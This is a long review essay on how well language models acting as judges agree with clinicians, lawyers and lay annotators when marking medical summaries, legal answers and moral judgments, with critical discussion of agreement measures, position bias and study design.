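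Language models have had difficulty judging the clinical completeness of medical answers, even with rubrics. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) treated an answer as complete if it included the information a patient needs to make a safe decision. They measured how often a model ranked a complete answer above an incomplete one, where 0.5 is chance. Three models using several rubrics scored between 0.49 and 0.56 on answers whose omissions clinicians had marked, and between 0.50 and 0.66 on answers from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians. GPT-4.1 had applied the HealthBench criteria, so the reference labels for those answers were partly a model's work.

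More detailed rubrics and worked examples made the judges flag more answers, but not more of the right ones. Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician flagged a missing warning about weights that could drop on the patient's abdomen, while the judge flagged a missing mention of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Finding an omission requires a standard for what belongs in the answer, and the models' standard differed from the clinicians'. Most of the judges' wrong flags were for gaps that clinicians considered unimportant.

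Model judges can also be harsher than clinicians. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that deal with patients, a jury of models scored within one point of clinicians 79% to 93% of the time, depending on the criterion. Clinicians came within one point of each other 63% to 93% of the time. But the jury's scores for clinical safety averaged 0.95 points lower than the clinicians', whereas o3-mini was lenient with summaries.

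### Six judges in a German hospital

The most thorough test so far of models as judges of medical text comes from University Hospital Essen. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) compared six models with clinicians on four sets of German texts and covered all three forms of judging. They used only open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers, because European privacy law restricts sending patients' data to outside companies. The models ranged from Magistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, to two versions of Qwen3 with 235 billion each.

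| Texts | Form of judging | Agreement among experts (Gwet's AC) | Agreement between judges and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Pointwise, seven criteria | 0.96 | 0.62 to 0.87 |
| 97 summaries of nursing records | Pointwise, ten criteria | 0.80 on the five-point criteria | 0.69 to 0.86 |
| 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a clinician and one by a model | Pairwise, five criteria | 0.78 | 0.20 to 0.50 |
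| 710 sections of letters explaining cancer recommendations to patients | Pass-or-fail, for clinical errors | 0.89 | 0.52 to 0.88 |

On the nursing summaries, most judges came as close to the experts' median score as a typical expert did. On the report summaries, every judge's average error was significantly larger than the experts' 0.53 points. Most of the difference came from the succinctness criterion, on which the judges were off by 1.05 to 1.40 points.

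The model judges did worst on pairwise judging, where none reached the experts' level of agreement. A judge that has passed a pointwise test therefore needs a new test before anyone uses it to compare systems. Each form of judging used different texts, so the result does not prove that comparing two texts is harder for a model than scoring one.

On the cancer letters, each judge had to find errors that an oncologist had rated major or critical. The share of these errors caught (recall) ranged from 13% for MedGemma, a model with extra medical training, to 90% for the standard version of the larger Qwen3. With the prompt that produced this 90% recall, Qwen3 also had the lowest agreement with the experts on this task, because it raised many false alarms. The reasoning version raised fewer false alarms but caught only 62% of the errors.

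Pakull and colleagues tried four set-ups: the plain criteria, the criteria with definitions from the codebook used to train the human raters, the criteria with worked examples, and a majority vote of three models. The definitions made pointwise scores worse for every model, by up to a quarter of a point. Worked examples improved them for three models, and examples also seem to have been what helped with the Cold War codebook. Pakull and colleagues suspect that written definitions replace the meaning a model already gives a word such as "thorough", but they did not test this. No prompt change helped any model on all three forms of judging, and the majority vote brought no measurable gain.

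### Order and authorship

Each model judged every pair of discharge summaries twice, with the order reversed the second time. The verdict changed on 17% to 34% of items, depending on the model. MedGemma agreed with the experts 54% of the time when the clinician's summary came first and 30% when it came second. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was much steadier, at 50% and 48%. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends testing for this instability at every level of clinical risk, but warns that a stable judge may still be unsafe.

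Pakull and colleagues also conclude from the direction of the changed votes that all the judges favoured text written by a model. After the swap, MedGemma changed its vote to the model's summary on 32% of items and to the clinician's on 2%. For Magistral, the figures were 24% and 5%.

This test is flawed because the direction of a changed vote depends on which summary was originally first. If the clinician's summary started in first place, a judge that prefers whichever summary comes first would switch to the model's summary after the swap. This explanation fits Magistral's results. Its accuracy fell 19 points, from 52% to 33%, when the clinician's summary moved to second place, and the gap between its two kinds of changed vote is also 19 points.

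Averaging over both orders removes the effect of position. MedGemma and Magistral then agree with the experts about 42% of the time, somewhat below the 50% expected by chance, on pairs where experts mostly preferred the clinician's summary. The two models may therefore favour model-written text, but 35 pairs are too few to say much. If they do favour it, self-recognition is probably not the main cause, because Qwen3 wrote the model's summaries and other judges moved towards them more than Qwen3 did.

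### Putting a judge in the panel's place

Pakull and colleagues estimated what would change if a hospital stopped asking its experts, which agreement levels alone don't show. For each form of judging, they chose a well-aligned model judge and compared its verdicts with the expert panel's. In pointwise scoring, the judge put 57.2% of items in a different category from the panel (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 64.8%). In pairwise judging, it picked a different winner 41.7% of the time (26.9% to 58.4%). In pass-or-fail judging, it missed 10.2% of major or critical errors (5% to 18%).

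These figures lack a human baseline. Replacing the panel with one of its own members would also change many scores, because experts' scores on the nursing summaries had a typical error of 0.82 points. The cancer letters have a similar problem. The list of errors combined those flagged by either of two oncologists, so each oncologist alone would have missed every error that only the other noticed. A miss rate of 10.2% might be no worse than a single oncologist's.

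The direction of the changes is more worrying than their number, because on most criteria the judge's scores differed from the panel's mainly in one direction. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored report summaries 1.31 points too high for succinctness and 0.66 points too high for accuracy, and nursing summaries 1.05 points too low for thoroughness. A hospital that used this judge to enforce a minimum accuracy score would approve summaries that its own clinicians would have rejected.

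A constant bias does less harm when the aim is to rank systems, because it raises or lowers all their scores together. Pakull and colleagues suggest that judges may still be useful for comparing versions of one model, though they did not test whether the rankings hold. One result gives reason to doubt that they do, because the same judge overrated the usefulness of report summaries and underrated that of nursing summaries. A correction based on one kind of text could therefore make scores on another kind worse.

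In the pairwise comparisons, experts preferred the clinician's discharge summary 84.6% of the time and the model's 7.4%, and called the rest a tie. The model judge preferred the clinician's 66.3% of the time and the model's 33.7%, which makes the model look much closer to human quality than the experts thought it was. Random mistakes by the judge could produce this shift, since they pull any lopsided result towards an even split, but the benchmark would still be misleading.

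At the Mayo Clinic, replacing physicians with the judge would have barely changed the estimate of the assistant's overall accuracy, which was 72.2% according to physicians and 71.1% according to the judge. The estimates were close because the judge's 50 wrong rejections and 35 wrong approvals nearly offset each other, but the judge was still wrong about 85 individual answers to patients.

### Cases on which experts agree

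For political texts, models had the most trouble where people disagreed. Pakull and colleagues report the reverse for pointwise clinical scores, with model judges diverging most from the experts where the experts were unanimous. If that is right, it is a concern, because clinicians would be most inclined to trust a model judge on clear cases.

However, much of this finding may come from the measure. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two distributions of labels and runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they do not overlap. Suppose four experts all give a summary a 4. A judge that also gives it a 4 gets a divergence of 0, while a judge that gives it a 5 gets 1, as would a judge that gives it a 1. If two experts instead give the summary a 4 and two give it a 5, the judge gets 0.31 for either score. A judge that picked 4 or 5 at random, without reading the summaries, would therefore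 average 0.5 on the unanimous summary and 0.31 on the divided one, and so appear to do worse on clear cases.

Pakull and colleagues acknowledge that the divergence measure is stricter where people agree, and their other results show the opposite trend. The judges' average distance from the experts' median fell slightly as consensus rose. In pairwise judging, accuracy rose steeply between low and medium consensus and then levelled off. Pakull and colleagues also suggest that judges drift towards average scores, which would be a real failure on clear cases. The divergence figures alone are not enough to distinguish this drift from the effect of the measure's strictness.

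A fairer test would set aside one expert at a time, as Nakamura and colleagues did with political texts, and check whether the judge or that expert came closer to the other experts on clear cases. Without such a test, the best evidence comes from the report summaries, where the experts agreed almost perfectly and every judge was further from their median than a typical expert was. Models can clearly miss a plain consensus among clinicians, even if they miss a contested one at least as often.

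### When the judge has an answer key

A reference answer gives a model judge something to compare with, but it can narrow what the judge considers. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) turned multiple-choice questions from Polish medical exams into open ones and had four models answer them. Medical experts and a model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then marked each answer right or wrong, and both could see the official answer. Of 743 answers, the judge accepted 270 and the experts accepted 220, with a kappa of 0.649 between them.

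The experts' kappa with one another was 0.921, but the researchers calculated it from only 15 shared control questions, after removing one expert as an outlier. The true gap between the judge and the experts is probably smaller than the difference between these two numbers.

To examine the reasons for disagreement, a senior physician reviewed 71 answers on which one expert had contradicted the unanimous verdict of seven model judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Fourteen answers contained the expected information but also an unnecessary addition with a mistake in it. The experts rejected all 14, and the models accepted them. Another 14 answers used medical terms that do not exist, such as blends of Polish and English, and the experts rejected 12 of them.

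The models were too strict in other cases. Without the multiple-choice options, some questions had more than one reasonable reading, and 20 answers were valid for a reading that the answer key did not cover. Experts accepted 19 of them, while the models rejected them for not matching the key. Many of these cases came from the expert who was later removed as an outlier. Without that person, only seven cases remain, and the experts accepted all seven.

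Both kinds of mistake come from marking answers by their overlap with the reference answer. A judge that works this way agrees with experts when answers are plainly right or plainly wrong, but it fails when an answer is right and also dangerous, which is where a patient would most need it to work. Since seven models from three families made the same mistakes, adding more models to a jury would not have caught them. Lasik and colleagues propose clearer instructions about extra content, which might have.

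### Which physician a model has to match

Experts' agreement varies as widely as models' does. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues, 2026), 11 models and eight physicians sorted 30 invented patients into three categories of heart risk under European guidelines. They were labelling patients rather than judging another system's text, but the results show unusually clearly how individual physicians differ. The eight physicians' weighted kappas against the consensus of three senior cardiologists ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, and their pooled kappa was 0.52.

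The models ranged from 0.40 to 0.69. The best of the eight physicians therefore did better than every model, and the worst did worse than all of them. If the study had recruited only one physician, its conclusion would have depended on which one. Six of the 11 models sometimes confused the lowest risk category with the highest, a mistake the physicians never made.

The models also made errors that a calculator would have prevented. Twenty of the patients needed a risk score calculated from values such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol, and the models' kappas on these patients ranged from 0.15 to 0.61. When the researchers ran the official calculation on the values the models had extracted from the notes, the kappas rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. The models had read the notes correctly but got the arithmetic or the thresholds wrong.

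### Why the results range so widely

Studies' results differ partly because they measure agreement in different ways. Suppose experts score half of a set of summaries 3 out of 5 and the other half 4, and a judge scores every summary one point higher.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Identical scores | 0% |
| Scores within one point | 100% |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency form | 1.00 |
| Gwet's AC2 with quadratic weights | 0.85 |
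| Krippendorff's alpha for numerical scores | about 0 |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −0.33 |

AC2 is the version of Gwet's measure for ordered scales. With quadratic weights, a miss of one point on a five-point scale earns 94% of the credit for a match, so a judge that never gives the experts' score can still rate as "almost perfect" on the usual scale for interpreting agreement. This is how the German judges could reach an AC2 of up to 0.87 on report summaries in an audit where replacing the panel changed most of the scores. A study that reports only measures that give credit for near misses may be right that a judge orders texts much as clinicians do, but it doesn't show whether their scores mean the same thing.

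Differences between models explain less than one might expect. The two favourable American studies used Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3-mini as judges, neither of which was the largest model of its time. Training models on medicine did not help either. MedGemma was among the weakest judges in Essen, and OpenBioLLM, another medical model, was close to chance at spotting incomplete answers. The way the prompts were prepared may matter more. Both American teams refined theirs on physician-labelled examples, while the German audit took its criteria and definitions directly from the human raters' materials.

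No study here gave a judge the same texts in two languages, so the effect of language is hard to isolate. Ferreira Santos and colleagues did give their models each patient's notes in both Portuguese and English and found no significant difference, but with 30 patients they could have detected only a large one. The German nursing summaries show that judges can approach expert level outside English. The judges usually accepted the invented Polish terms when they could guess the meaning, which is the clearest sign of a language problem. According to Collaco and colleagues, Williams and colleagues (2026) found that results varied by language when models judged answers to community health workers. The best judge in that study equalled clinicians on four of 11 criteria.

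The task makes the largest difference. Physicians at the Mayo Clinic marked 28% of the assistant's answers as incorrect, and someone could have found 90% of these by reading only the 29% of answers that the judge flagged. In one of the datasets that DeLucia and colleagues used, clinicians marked a similar share of answers, 34%, as incomplete. But for a judge to catch 90% of those, clinicians would have had to read more than 90% of all the answers, so the judge would have saved them almost no work.

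## Lawyers and models marking the same legal answers

A legal answer can reach the right result through an argument that no court would accept. Lawyers therefore mark the argument as well as the result, and an argument is harder to check against a source than a dose or a diagnosis. When models mark the same work, their agreement with lawyers ranges from almost none to fairly close, depending largely on what the marker has to decide.

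### A judgment-writing exam in Poland

Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, gave three models the 2025 qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model, each wrote a judgment on a set of facts. The official examining committee and GPT-4o both marked the judgments out of 100. GPT-4o had criteria drawn from the committee's documents, along with a twelve-point list of correct answers. Passing requires at least 50 points and no fundamental errors.

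| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1: committee / GPT-4o | Claude 4 Sonnet: committee / GPT-4o | Bielik: committee / GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Flow of logic (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
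| Total | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

The committee failed all three judgments, while GPT-4o passed them all comfortably. GPT-4o's totals span only five points, compared with 29 for the committee's, and it ranked Claude's judgment above GPT-4.1's. Two criteria, legal provisions and analysis of the facts, account for over three quarters of the gap between GPT-4o and the committee. For the flow of logic, GPT-4o was instead prompted to mark how precise and enforceable the ruling was, but that criterion carried too few points for this to explain much.

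The committee warned of "deceptive fluency", text that has the format and tone of a real ruling but is legally unsound. Its own members had thought the judgments looked sound at first glance. On closer reading, they found that GPT-4.1 had confused the content of a bid with its supporting documents, argued about a problem that was not in the case, and cited barely relevant earlier rulings. Claude had cited articles that do not exist.

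GPT-4o's comments suggest how it could miss so much despite having the official answers. In the case, a public buyer had rejected a bid over an incomplete document. Under the official solution, the buyer should have asked for the missing material under Article 107(2) of the procurement law. Bielik's judgment relied on Article 107(3), which restricts such additions. The answer list gave GPT-4o the right article but did not indicate how serious it was to rely on the wrong one. GPT-4o noted the difference, called it a "minor discrepancy" and deducted two points out of 30, whereas the committee thought Bielik had misidentified the core legal issue.

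Part of the gap may also come from a marking convention that GPT-4o's prompt did not mention. The committee seems to have given no credit for citing provisions that the exam paper supplied, and it criticized Bielik and GPT-4.1 for relying on them.

Three judgments and one model judge from 2024 cannot support a conclusion as broad as the paper's title. The committee also knew that models had written the texts, because rules on disclosing exam questions prevented a blind comparison. This may have made its marking harsher, but it cannot explain the non-existent articles in the texts. The paper's summary of the committee's reasons contradicts itself about how many adjudicators the case required. The committee gave joint marks, so the study has no figure for agreement between experts. Having GPT-4o mark some human candidates' scripts would have helped show whether it gives everyone nearly 90.

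### One issue at a time

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) breaks marking into much smaller questions. Its dataset, LEGIT, organises Korean court judgments into trees of legal issues, and records a party's argument and the court's conclusion for each issue. In one case, the top issue is whether an insurer must pay out for a death. That depends on whether the contract covers the event, which in turn depends on whether the accident was sudden, fortuitous and external. A model reads the facts and predicts the court's decision, with reasons. For each issue, the marker then decides whether the model's answer raised it and whether the answer reached the same conclusion as the court.

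Seven licensed lawyers, working in two separate groups, marked answers to 44 problems containing 300 issues. Krippendorff's alpha between the two groups was 0.87. Alpha between the lawyers and the GPT and Gemini judges ranged from 0.62 to 0.74. It was lower for Gemma 3, at 0.53 for the 12-billion-parameter version and 0.20 for the 4-billion-parameter version. The best judges agreed with the lawyers far more than GPT-4o agreed with the Polish committee, but clearly less than the lawyers agreed with each other.

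The list also made the lawyers' work easier. They spent 12.78 hours in total, about 77 seconds per issue, and their high agreement probably comes as much from the narrow questions as from their training.

These alphas measure agreement on a total score out of ten. An answer earns five points for predicting the court's final order, up to two for covering the issues and up to three for correct conclusions. Checking the final order mostly means comparing two texts, so much of the agreement could come from those five points. That makes the alphas weaker evidence of agreement on the individual issues than they look.

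When the judges made mistakes on those issues, they were usually too lenient. Gemini 2.0 Flash often credited an answer with an issue or conclusion that the lawyers thought was missing, and rarely did the reverse. This happened even though the lawyers' instructions were to be generous about coverage and accept any legally equivalent argument. Their instructions for conclusions were strict, down to the exact sum and the date from which interest runs. Lee and colleagues think the models mistake similar legal concepts for the same one. They also found that some smaller models were stricter than larger ones from the same family and closer to the lawyers, so a bigger model is not necessarily a better marker.

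A list taken from a court's judgment gives no credit for a good argument that the court never considered. LEGIT also leaves out whether the answer cites the right sources, partly because many different Supreme Court decisions can support the same point. Yet GPT-4o and the Polish committee differed most on the use of legal provisions.

### What 97% agreement and a kappa of 0.14 show

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 assessed 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The Court's test has four steps: whether the state interfered with free expression, whether the law provided for the interference, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students checked whether each step was present in GPT-5.4's answers and scored how comprehensive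 it was from 1 to 5, with the Court's own reasoning for comparison. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro marked the same answers using the same protocol.

The three students agreed 97% of the time on whether a step was present, but their kappa was only 0.14. Both figures compare the students only with one another. The students gave 720 verdicts on 240 steps, and the published figures imply that only 13 of those verdicts were "absent". Those 13 were spread over 11 steps, and all three students never marked the same step absent.

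The 97% therefore shows that the students nearly always found all four steps. This is informative about GPT-5.4, but it does not show that the students could recognise a missing step. The kappa shows that when one student thought a step was missing, the others usually disagreed. But it is based on so few verdicts that changing one could have raised it to 0.27, so it is poor evidence that the students were careless.

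Raina and colleagues call the low kappa an artefact of skewed labels. That is a fair defence of the students, but the same skew makes the labels a very weak test of the judges. The judges matched the students' consensus on 96% to 98% of steps, and a program that always answered "present" would have matched it on about 99%.

Scoring comprehensiveness is closer to what the Polish committee did. The students' scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but their alpha was only 0.09. The judges agreed with one another more (alpha 0.41), but their rank correlations with the students' average score were only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not valid, meaning they agree with one another but not with people.

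The second half of that conclusion is less well supported than the first. If 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one student's scores, the average of three students has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a perfect judge would correlate with it at only about 0.5. The students' scores are therefore too noisy to show whether GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is respectable or poor.

Averages over many answers are more stable. Students and judges ranked three prompts for GPT-5.4 in the same order, and both put the prompt containing an expert's description of the four steps first. But they disagreed about GPT-5.4's weaknesses. The students found the most serious problems in the necessity step under every prompt, while the judges gave their lowest scores to the legitimate aim step under two of the three.

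At the necessity step, the Court weighs competing interests. In Tergek v Türkiye, which concerned printouts sent to a prisoner, the Court accepted that staff could not reasonably be expected to check large numbers of photocopies for hidden messages. GPT-5.4's analysis left out this practical point and scored 2 out of 5.

### Passages that are meant to justify an outcome

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) studied whether passages from a case before the same court, read on their own, justify its outcome. They used two automatic techniques to pick out the passages behind a classifier's predictions in ten cases, and a legal expert chose passages from the same cases. A second expert then judged whether each of the 30 sets of passages supported a finding that the state had violated the European Convention on Human Rights, and whether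 it was sufficient to establish the violation. Three language models judged the same sets, with and without four examples of the expert's verdicts.

| Judge | Sufficiency, no examples: kappa (95% interval) | Sufficiency, with examples | Support, no examples | Support, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.40 (0.05 to 0.71) | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 0.22 (−0.07 to 0.53) | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
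| Gemma 2 27B | −0.03 (−0.35 to 0.31) | 0.20 | −0.23 | 0.15 |

A kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 is usually called fair. Llama has the highest kappa, 0.40, but its interval ranges from almost no agreement to considerable agreement. The 30 sets come from ten cases, so they provide less information than 30 separate cases would.

A more basic problem with the support figures is that the expert and the models answered different questions. The expert decided whether the passages supported the existence of a violation, while the models were prompted to decide whether the passages connected the facts to the relevant article of the Convention. An article on family life can apply to a custody dispute in which the state did nothing wrong, so a model could follow its prompt and still disagree with the expert.

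Only one expert judged the final sets, so it is also unclear what a good kappa would have been. The nearest thing to a benchmark is from the study's training phase, when a team of legal experts judged individual passages and reached an alpha of 0.73 for one technique and 0.53 for the other. Namazov and colleagues conclude that current open-weight models are not reliable enough for this work. The three they tested were already old by 2026, so the conclusion may not hold for newer ones.

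### Labels for judicial philosophy

Models come closer to lawyers on a task that seems at least as open to interpretation. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three law-trained annotators label 220 US Supreme Court opinions on 14 contrasts. One contrast was between natural law, which ties a law's validity to morality, and legal positivism, which ties it to how the law was made. For each contrast, the annotators chose one side, the other, or "hard to say".

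The annotators agreed with one another 69% of the time, with a kappa of 0.47, and leading models agreed with them about as often. The five contrasts on which people agreed most were also the five on which models agreed most with people. There was no answer key, but the choices were fixed and the annotators agreed only moderately, which makes it easier for models to match them, as it did with the political texts that divided graduate students. Models agreed with the annotators more when the models read the majority opinion and the dissent together, perhaps because each makes the other's philosophy easier to see.

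Zheng and colleagues distinguish cases where the model and the lawyer took opposite sides from cases where only one of them chose "hard to say". This matters in practice because a lawyer can step in when a model answers "hard to say", but may not notice when it confidently picks the wrong side.

### Whether a supplied answer is enough

These results suggest that models can mark poorly even when they have an answer to check against. GPT-4o had the official solution to the Polish exam, and the judges of GPT-5.4's assessments had the Court's reasoning. LEGIT, by contrast, asked about each point separately and used a formula to weigh the points. GPT-4o had to weigh them itself, and the treatment of Article 107 shows an error in that weighing.

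Other evidence supports this, but it is limited. Lee and colleagues also gave model judges the full court judgment and asked for a single score from 0 to 10. The judges agreed with one another less than when they used the issue list. However, this comparison involved no lawyers, and the European study shows that models can agree with one another while matching people poorly. Raina and colleagues cite two more studies from 2025. Chlapanis and colleagues found that model judges matched experts on Greek bar exam answers only when the rubric pointed to specific passages in an expert's annotated solution. Enguehard and colleagues found that splitting legal answers into small points brought model judges closer to experts even without a reference answer.

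Dividing up the question may therefore matter more than supplying the answer. Testing this would require the same lawyers and judges to mark the same answers both ways, which none of these studies did. The Polish exam and LEGIT also differ in language, judge and type of law.

An answer key may also lack the rule that decides the case. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tests models on Korean fire-safety law, which spreads its rules over linked documents. Whether a storey counts as "windowless", for example, depends on a definition of floor area in a separate building decree. Five models answered 79% to 86% of multiple-choice questions correctly when they had both documents that a question required. When they had only one, they should have responded that the question could not be answered, but they did so only 43% to 72% of the time. Extra training on legal text made the two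 models that received it worse at this. The models were answering questions rather than marking answers, but a model marking with half of the relevant law might be just as ready to give a verdict.

The human judgments in these studies come from only one committee, seven practising lawyers, three students, three annotators and one expert. Most of the studies cover a single court or a narrow area of law, and a model that does well on Korean insurance law may do poorly on Polish procurement law. LEGIT excludes cases in which the judge has discretion over, for example, how much to award for distress or how to divide blame for an accident. Two lawyers could defend different figures in such a case, so the court's figure would be a poor standard for marking answers.

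## Moral judgment: comparing verdicts and the reasons given for them

No licence qualifies someone to judge what is right, as licences qualify people to practise medicine or law. *Limitations of Computational Morality* notes that philosophers dispute whether moral expertise is even possible. The nearest candidates are moral philosophers, professional ethicists and clergy, who know the arguments well but often disagree about the answers. MedEthEx, an early program for advising physicians, was trained on a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. It needed one definite verdict per case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that it could only approximate the particular ethicist who had trained it.

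Most studies avoid the problem by comparing models with lay annotators. They show whether a model's judgments match those of a particular group of laypeople, but not whether those judgments are good.

### Matching the majority's verdict

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared both the verdicts and the reasons behind them. They took 500 short English items from ETHICS, a widely used set of moral questions, with 100 from each of five domains:

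| Domain | What the annotator decides |
|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Whether an action is wrong |
| Deontology | Whether an excuse for not doing a duty is reasonable |
| Justice | Whether an expectation or treatment is reasonable |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two options is better for overall welfare |
| Virtue | Whether a person shows a given trait |

Three people from a pool of five labelled each item, and seven models labelled the same items. The three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the human majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of items. Four smaller open models matched it on 78.5% to 85.9%. The frontier models matched the majority less often on justice items (82% to 88%) than on commonsense morality items (91% to 94%).

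Pairs of people agreed 88.1% of the time, so the frontier models appear to do about as well. The published kappas, about 0.85 between the models and the majority and 0.755 among the people, are not comparable because they assume different rates of chance agreement. Working backwards from the formula gives about 22% for the models and 51% for the people. Questions with two possible answers should give a rate near 50%, so the 22% probably comes from pooling the answers from all five domains into one list. With 51% for both, the models' kappa would be about 0.77.

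The published figures imply that a frontier model would agree with a single annotator between 82% and 89% of the time, after correcting for the advantage it gets from being compared with a majority. This assumes the model sided with the majority at least half the time on items that split the annotators. The corrected rate is still close to the rate at which annotators agree with each other.

### Overlap in the reasons

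In commonsense morality, anyone who called an action wrong also chose one or more reasons from ten principles, including harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping, justice and respectfulness. Machidon and colleagues compared these choices using Jaccard overlap, which is the number of principles that both annotators chose divided by the number that either chose:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In an invented example, someone promises to drive a friend to the airport, goes to a party instead and claims that the car broke down. Two people and two models all call the action wrong, but they pick different principles to explain why. The first person picks promise-keeping and truthfulness, and the second picks promise-keeping and harm. They share one of the three principles they picked between them, so their overlap is 0.33. The first model picks truthfulness, harm and respectfulness. It shares one of four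 principles with the first person, an overlap of 0.25. The second model picks harm and respectfulness, so it shares two of three principles with the first model, an overlap of 0.67.

The real results have the same pattern. For deontology, annotators chose from the same principles and also picked one option for the status of the excuse. For justice, they picked one reason. Where annotators could pick only one option, the figure is the share of identical answers.

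| Reasons compared | People with people | Frontier models with each other | Open models with each other | People with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles in commonsense morality (Jaccard) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.566 | 0.350 |
| Principles in deontology (Jaccard) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.297 | 0.235 |
| Status of the excuse in deontology | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.522 | 0.537 |
| Reason in justice | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.573 | 0.648 |

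The last column appears to combine frontier and open models, so the frontier models' own overlap with people may be somewhat different.

In commonsense morality, harm was the most common reason for both people and models, but people chose it more often (41.3% of their choices, against 34.7% for the frontier models). The frontier models chose respectfulness more often than people did (25.7% against 18.4%) and chose promise-keeping and truthfulness less often. In deontology, people chose promise-keeping most often (26.9%). Models chose it much less often than people did, and chose harm, respectfulness and justice more often.

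The widest gap was over excuses. People most often called an excuse irrelevant to the duty (37.9%), while frontier models most often called it morally wrong (57.0%). In one item, someone who is supposed to pay at a toll booth refuses because the car is stolen. All three people and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the people marked it irrelevant, while every model marked it morally wrong.

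### Whether different reasons mean misalignment

Machidon and colleagues argue that a model that gives the right verdicts for different reasons may go wrong on new cases. The argument is good in principle. For example, someone who objects to broken promises only because they are disrespectful or harmful might see little wrong with breaking a promise to a person who has since died, but someone who thinks promises are binding in themselves would object.

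The overlap figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Overlap was 0.350 between people and models, but only 0.420 among people themselves, and in deontology the difference was just 0.03. Most of the apparent gap between people and models therefore also exists between one person and another. Overlap also falls when one side selects more options. If a person picks harm, and a model picks harm, justice and respectfulness, their overlap is only 0.33, even though the model included the person's whole answer.

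With only five annotators, one person's tendency to cite promise-keeping could noticeably change the human profile. All five also had broadly Central European backgrounds, and annotators from elsewhere might have cited some reasons more or less often.

Some of the gap may come from how people and models understood the form. Stealing a car is wrong but has no bearing on the toll, so both answers to the toll-booth item are defensible, yet the annotators had to choose one. If the instructions had said that "morally wrong" refers to the excuse and not to the surrounding situation, many of the models' answers might have changed, much as clearer codebooks changed labels in political science.

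The stated reasons may not have produced the verdicts. The answer format listed the verdict before the reasons, so a model could have settled on "wrong" and then picked principles that sounded suitable, as people also do. Machidon and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the reasons only as what each side expressed.

A more direct test would change one consideration at a time. Researchers could take an item everyone calls wrong, remove the promise but leave the harm, and see whether people's and models' verdicts change together. If they do, the difference in vocabulary matters little. The study did not include such pairs.

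The similarity among frontier models is the result least affected by these objections. Their overlap of 0.687 is far higher than the overlap among people, so consulting three of them would mostly produce the same moral outlook.

### Who misses moral content

Researchers can also compare moral judgments by asking annotators which moral concerns a text expresses. Moral foundations theory, from psychology, groups these concerns under care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, each paired with its opposite. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick label more than 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news passages that nearly 700 people had already labelled. On average, the models missed 19.4% of the moral content, while people missed 52.7%. The models wrongly flagged a concern 16.1% of the time, compared with 10.1% for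 people. Skorski and Landowska conclude that models typically rank among the top quarter of annotators.

That ranking depends on an answer key that the researchers had to estimate. Their statistical method infers the true label of each text and the reliability of each annotator together, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable. They added each model as one more annotator. The news passages averaged only 1.3 human labels each, so the model supplied over 40% of the labels used to estimate the key it was then scored against. If a model readily flags moral content and the method rates it as reliable, human annotators will appear to miss much of that content.

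The choice of answer key can reverse the result. The same researchers had earlier counted a text as moral if any annotator flagged it, and by that standard the models missed more than expected. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick came last, behind all six trained coders, at judging whether a Reddit comment had any moral content.

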